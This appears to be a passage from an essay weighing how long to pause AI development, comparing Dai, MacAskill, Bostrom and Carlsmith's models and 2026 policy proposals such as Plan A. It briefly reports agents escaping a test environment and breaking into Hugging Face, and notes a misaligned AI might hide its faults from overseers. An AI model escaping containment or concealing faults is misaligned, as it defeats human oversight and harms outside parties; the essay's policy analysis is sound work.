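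The result depends heavily on the assumption that the four problems are independent. If they were certain to be solved or missed together, the chance of solving all four would be the same as for one, and the second decade would add only half as much as the first. If there is only some chance of this, and the problems are otherwise independent, the second decade adds more than the first only when that chance is below about 11%.

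Some correlation seems likely, because a government that ignores good advice about digital minds will probably ignore it about other things. Dai's own hope for metaphilosophy also suggests a correlation, since a theory of good philosophical reasoning would help with every philosophical problem.

Dai's calculation also assumes that solving only three of the four problems is worth nothing. If each solution secured a quarter of the possible value, the expected value would follow the curve for one problem. But MacAskill can't easily make this objection, because he and Moorhouse argue that a future can lose most of its value through a single moral mistake.

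Dai claims only that multiplication can make returns rise, or at least diminish more slowly, which is correct. But multiplication explains only part of the disagreement. Even for a single problem, on Dai's curve, extending from ten years to twenty is worth nearly eight times as much as extending from six months to a year, because the chance of failure takes a decade to halve.

Suppose AI made the research twenty times as fast, so that the chance of failure halved every six months. The chance of solving all four problems would then rise from 0.06 to 0.32 in six months and to 0.59 in a year, and after ten years almost nothing would be left to gain. Multiplying the chances would still produce rising returns, but over months instead of decades. So Dai and MacAskill disagree mostly about whether AI can speed up philosophy as much as it speeds up mathematics. Dai fears that AI could even slow philosophy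 down by producing bad arguments that people find convincing.

### Waiting for cleverer people

Dai gives two other reasons why later years of a pause could be worth more than earlier ones. The first is human enhancement. If people learned to have much more intelligent children, each generation could work on the problems faster than the last.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the biological research takes five years and the first enhanced children need another twenty-five to grow up and train, so that they start work in year 30. If they then tripled the rate of progress, a forty-year pause would produce sixty years' worth of ordinary research. A twenty-five-year pause would produce only twenty-five years' worth, because it would end five years before they started work.

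Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026), also expects biological enhancement to take more than a decade. AI could speed up the early research, but the enhanced people would still be few and think at the speed of a biological brain. Copying human brains into computers would avoid both limits, since the copies could run fast and in large numbers. But Carlsmith thinks the technology is far off, and cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly. AI could help with this too, though he expects it to be easier to build AI systems that do good safety research.

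Enhancement also raises moral questions. Carlsmith asks how people would treat the enhanced, and whether some of the enhanced might seek power, as people fear AI will. Persson and Savulescu's warning about cognitive enhancement applies here too. Nobody knows how much intelligence helps with ethics. Cleverer philosophers might settle population ethics, or they might keep disagreeing about it with more sophisticated arguments.

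Dai's other reason is that humanity may at some point understand the situation well enough to make nearly the best decision about AI, for example to keep development paused until the risk was acceptable. The last year before that threshold would be extremely valuable, because everything after it would go better.

But nobody knows where the threshold is. If it is equally likely to come in any of the next fifty years, each extra year of pause adds two percentage points to the chance of reaching it, so returns are constant. That supports a long pause more strongly than MacAskill's logarithm does, but less strongly than the idea of a threshold first suggests.

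### One pause or several

Someone else in the discussion thought a pause might be ten times as valuable once AI could help with the problems. If the public will accept only one pause, this is a strong argument for saving it until then. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) lists pausing early among the ways a pause could do harm, because people might decide it had been pointless and refuse another when they needed it.

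Dai asks why there should be only one pause. An early pause would make a later one easier by leaving behind inspectors, agreements and a precedent. It would also give people time to make the next AI systems better at philosophy, so that the later pause achieved more. Dai worries that plans for managing fast progress could make people overconfident and so weaken support for any pause.

Suppose an early pause is worth 1 and a later one 10. The early pause is then worthwhile unless it reduces the chance of the later one by more than ten percentage points. If the later pause would otherwise have a 30% chance of happening, an early pause that cut this to 25% would still be worthwhile (1 + 2.5 is more than 3), but one that cut it to 15% would not (1 + 1.5 is less than 3).

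Events in 2026 give Dai a little support. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because of officials' concerns. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI later paused some of its frontier development after its agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Calls for a slowdown grew during the same months. But these delays were short, and most people barely noticed them. A pause that eliminated jobs or delayed medicines could turn the public against the next one.

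### The price of waiting

Bostrom argues that building superintelligence is more like risky heart surgery than Russian roulette, because the patient will die without the operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligent AI might cure most of what kills them.

In his simplest model, people today have an average of 40 years left to live, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone, the launch raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk up to about 97%.

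Of course, people could also wait for the risk to fall. Let *p* be the risk of launching today, *r* the continuous rate at which safety research reduces it, and *m* and *m′* the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). The length of delay that maximises life expectancy is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m* + *r*)/(*m* − *m′*)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. It produces these delays:

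| Risk of launching today | Risk falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

A long delay helps little if safety research is very fast, because little risk soon remains, or if it is very slow, because most people would die of other causes before the launch became much safer. Long delays therefore make sense mostly when the risk is high and falls slowly.

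The best delay also differs from person to person. The old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose. With a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the average person should want to wait nine years, but someone with only ten years to live should want to wait about four months.

In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom deliberately counts only the interests of people alive now. He says in the LessWrong discussion of the paper that he would not endorse that standpoint all things considered, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible view. A critic in that discussion predicted that people would quote the paper in support of going faster anyway. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing, a position he calls abhorrent in the present circumstances.

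How long to wait before launching advanced AI depends greatly on whether future generations count. Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of death at 0.75%, because about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. He puts the yearly risk that something other than AI, such as an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity's future at 0.1%. Suppose the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, and a successful launch would remove these other dangers completely. Someone who wants today's people to survive should then wait about 19 years, until the launch risk is about 7%, while someone who wants humanity to survive should wait about 38 years, until it is about 1%.

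So whether to wait nine years or thirty-eight depends partly on how much future people count, which is a question in population ethics. This is good evidence for the reasoning-first view's claim that unsettled philosophy already matters for practical decisions. It is also a difficulty for that view, because people have to make that choice before they have settled the philosophical questions it depends on.

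The motives of the people deploying AI also affect timing. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks, so giving them better safety techniques might not make the world safer, because they could use the improvement to launch sooner.

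These models leave out much of what Dai fears. Bostrom defines catastrophe as human extinction, so a future in which everyone lives for centuries and mistreats trillions of digital minds counts as a success. Anyone who cares about those minds would have to count that future as a failure, along with extinction, and would usually want to wait longer for advanced AI.

In a more detailed model, Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers can test the finished system. Progress is very fast for weeks or months, fast for about another year, and then slows down. The best plan is often to finish the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This supports MacAskill's later pause if the main problem is whether the AI is safe. But having the system would not help much with population ethics unless it was also good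 at philosophy.

### How long a pause could last

A pause of 38 years may be best in theory but impossible in practice. Carlsmith thinks a wise and well-coordinated civilisation would hold back superintelligence for at least several years, and he wants governments to "build the brakes" even if they do not use them yet. He is much less hopeful about pauses lasting decades.

Carlsmith's main concern is that AI can improve without more computer chips. Inspectors can find large data centres, but they can't easily find a small team working out how to train AI more efficiently. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and a project with a hundredth would take about four and a half.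 Progress would probably be slower during a pause, because researchers would have less computing power for experiments. He thinks that, for at least a few years, a large coalition could be fairly confident that nobody was building catastrophically dangerous AI.

A longer pause would require governments to monitor research itself, perhaps worldwide. Carlsmith finds the necessary surveillance frightening, and one of his biggest worries about restraint is that it could concentrate power. Hanson made much the same objection to the long reflection, and it applies more to Dai's plan than to MacAskill's.

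Even on Dai's figures, a short pause would be well worth having, although rising returns are a reason to want a long one. After five years, *f*(*x*)^4, the chance of solving all four problems, has nearly tripled from 0.06 to about 0.17.

### Why the race continues

Many people see reasons to wait, but companies and governments keep racing. They may care more about winning than about other people's safety, underestimate the danger, or want to slow down but expect their rivals to carry on. Carlsmith has a simple model that helps separate these explanations. In it, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country rushes and builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

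Suppose you value a future led by your side at 100, one led by your rival at 40, a shared future at 70, and extinction at 0 (all invented values). If your rival goes slowly, rushing is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 to you, and going slowly is worth 0.9 × 70 = 63. If your rival rushes, going slowly is worth 0.4 × 40 = 16, and rushing is worth 33 if each side has an even chance of finishing first. So you should do whatever you expect your rival to do. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, and Carlsmith thinks it is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side should rush whatever the other does.

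Small changes to the model produce the other two explanations.

| | You rush, rival goes slowly | Both go slowly | Both rush |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values and risks | 50 | 63 | 33 |
| You value a shared future at only 50 | 50 | 45 | 33 |
| You think rushing carries only a 10% risk for either side | 90 | 63 | 63 |

With the original numbers, distrust is the only obstacle to going slowly. Going slowly is the better choice for a side that is more than about 57% sure its rival will do the same, so inspections that raise confidence above that level would be enough.

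In the second row you are more selfish, and would break a promise to go slowly if you could get away with it. But you would still prefer both sides going slowly to both rushing, so you would sign an enforceable treaty. The third row is the hardest case for diplomacy, because someone who thinks the danger is small gains nothing even from a perfectly enforced treaty. That person needs better evidence or better judgement about the risk.

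Selfishness does not fully explain why people rush, because rushing endangers them too. By Bostrom's formula, even an average person who cared only about his own life would want to wait nine years if the risk started at 50% and fell by a tenth each year. A selfish person who rushes probably thinks the risk is much lower, has little time left to live, or expects someone else to build the AI anyway.

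Several people in the industry describe the race as a coordination failure. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that many of them think a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no lab can risk stopping alone. According to Quartz, Anthropic said in June 2026 that a pause by one company would mostly change who was in the lead. It reportedly thinks a credible slowdown would need several leading labs in different countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped.

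Ignorance of the danger is a poor explanation for these companies' behavior. Axios quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI had just released a more powerful model. Some governments and investors may still underestimate the risk, and Carlsmith warns that a player who does not believe in the danger may rush no matter what others do.

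*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) puts more weight on money. Karpf agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He would not let AI companies regulate themselves, even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

AI companies' statements cannot settle whether failed coordination or profit keeps them from slowing down, because a company that wants to stop and one that only wants to look responsible will both say they would stop if their rivals did. Their response to a real offer of a joint slowdown would tell us more. A company that opposes inspections it can afford, when its rivals have agreed to the same ones, probably has some reason other than distrust. Until somebody makes such an offer, failed coordination seems the best explanation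 for why the labs that have asked for a slowdown have not slowed down, with profit making it easier for them to keep waiting.

Pessimism about coordination can also help cause coordination to fail. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* makes fun of people who think they might build a machine that remakes the world as a paradise but think it delusional to hope the builders could agree to slow down. In a stag hunt, a country that assumes its rival will cheat has a reason to rush, which gives its rival a reason to rush too.

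### What the proposals of 2026 ask for

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which thezvi reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warn that AI could soon automate AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They say society may need more time to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but, as thezvi notes, they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

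Amodei called for a slower pace in September and set out principles for legislation in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risks of AI depend on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. He proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and a government power to block dangerous training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks the Democrats' takeover of Congress in January could revive stalled legislation, though the White House may resist.

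A 90-day delay could catch a dangerous fault in a model. If MacAskill is right about the value of early months, several such delays could help considerably. But on Dai's curve, 90 days would raise the chance of solving all four problems by less than half a percentage point.

The most ambitious proposal is AI 2040: Plan A, from Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project. They imagine a deal in which the United States and China inspect each other's data centres and stop AI from improving itself at a runaway pace. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the plan has four principles:

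- *Buying time:* progress continues at a more ordinary speed, and superintelligence arrives around 2040.
- *Open research:* companies publish how they train their models and what values they give them.
- *Wide access:* other companies and countries can catch up with the leaders.
- *Reversibility:* if the deal breaks down, each side can destroy the data centres built since it began, so that the race does not resume at a much higher speed.

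Under Plan A, development would pause in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts. Vast numbers of these systems would then work on alignment. Kokotajlo thinks a few months would not be enough, because a misaligned AI might hide its faults until it was too late to correct them. His team thinks there is a 5 to 20% chance that something like Plan A happens, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does.

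*Introducing Plan A*, a summary by a writer who contributed to the project, explains why the plan does not allow more time. The United States and China might each hide about 1.5% of their chips, which could let a secret project reach dangerous AI in somewhat more than a decade. Arms-control deals also tend to collapse. The START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, while the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

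Plan A is close to what MacAskill wants, with a slower approach to human-level AI and a long pause when it arrives. It would also allow some of the time Dai wants for metaphilosophy, though it relies far more on AI systems to do the work.

None of these proposals gives moral or philosophical unreadiness as a main reason to slow down. The letter's reasons concern understanding, control, security and oversight. Kokotajlo lists five dangers: misuse, lost jobs, world war, concentrated power and loss of control. Some of these dangers would be less serious if people were kinder or wiser, but the remedies he proposes are technical and political.

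Amodei came closest in an essay from January 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his description of AI as a rite of passage that "will test who we are as a species". In the same essay, he doubted whether humanity's social, political and technological systems "possess the maturity to wield" the power that AI will bring. This remark is more about institutions than people's ethics. In June, he returned to institutions in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing governments to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

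Plan A sets aside time for philosophy. According to *Introducing Plan A*, people would use the pause to decide what values AI should have, and whether it should obey governments, follow the general will of humanity or search for moral truths on its own. After 2040, superintelligent systems would solve whatever philosophical problems can be solved. The pause can continue for as long as alignment remains unsolved, but the plan has no similar rule for ethics. Development could go ahead if the systems were safe, even if nobody yet knew which of them could suffer.

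A practical reason to leave out such a rule is that inspectors have no test for whether humanity is wise enough to continue, though they can count chips and test whether a model follows instructions. A government that suspected its rival of stalling could not tell whether the rival's philosophical doubts were sincere.

A narrower rule would be easier to enforce. A treaty could forbid companies from running very large numbers of possibly conscious programs until an independent panel had published its reasons for thinking that the programs would not suffer. Inspectors could check whether the panel had published, and the pause on that one activity would end once it had. The panel might still get the philosophy wrong, but the rule would at least require someone to do it before companies ran programs on that scale.
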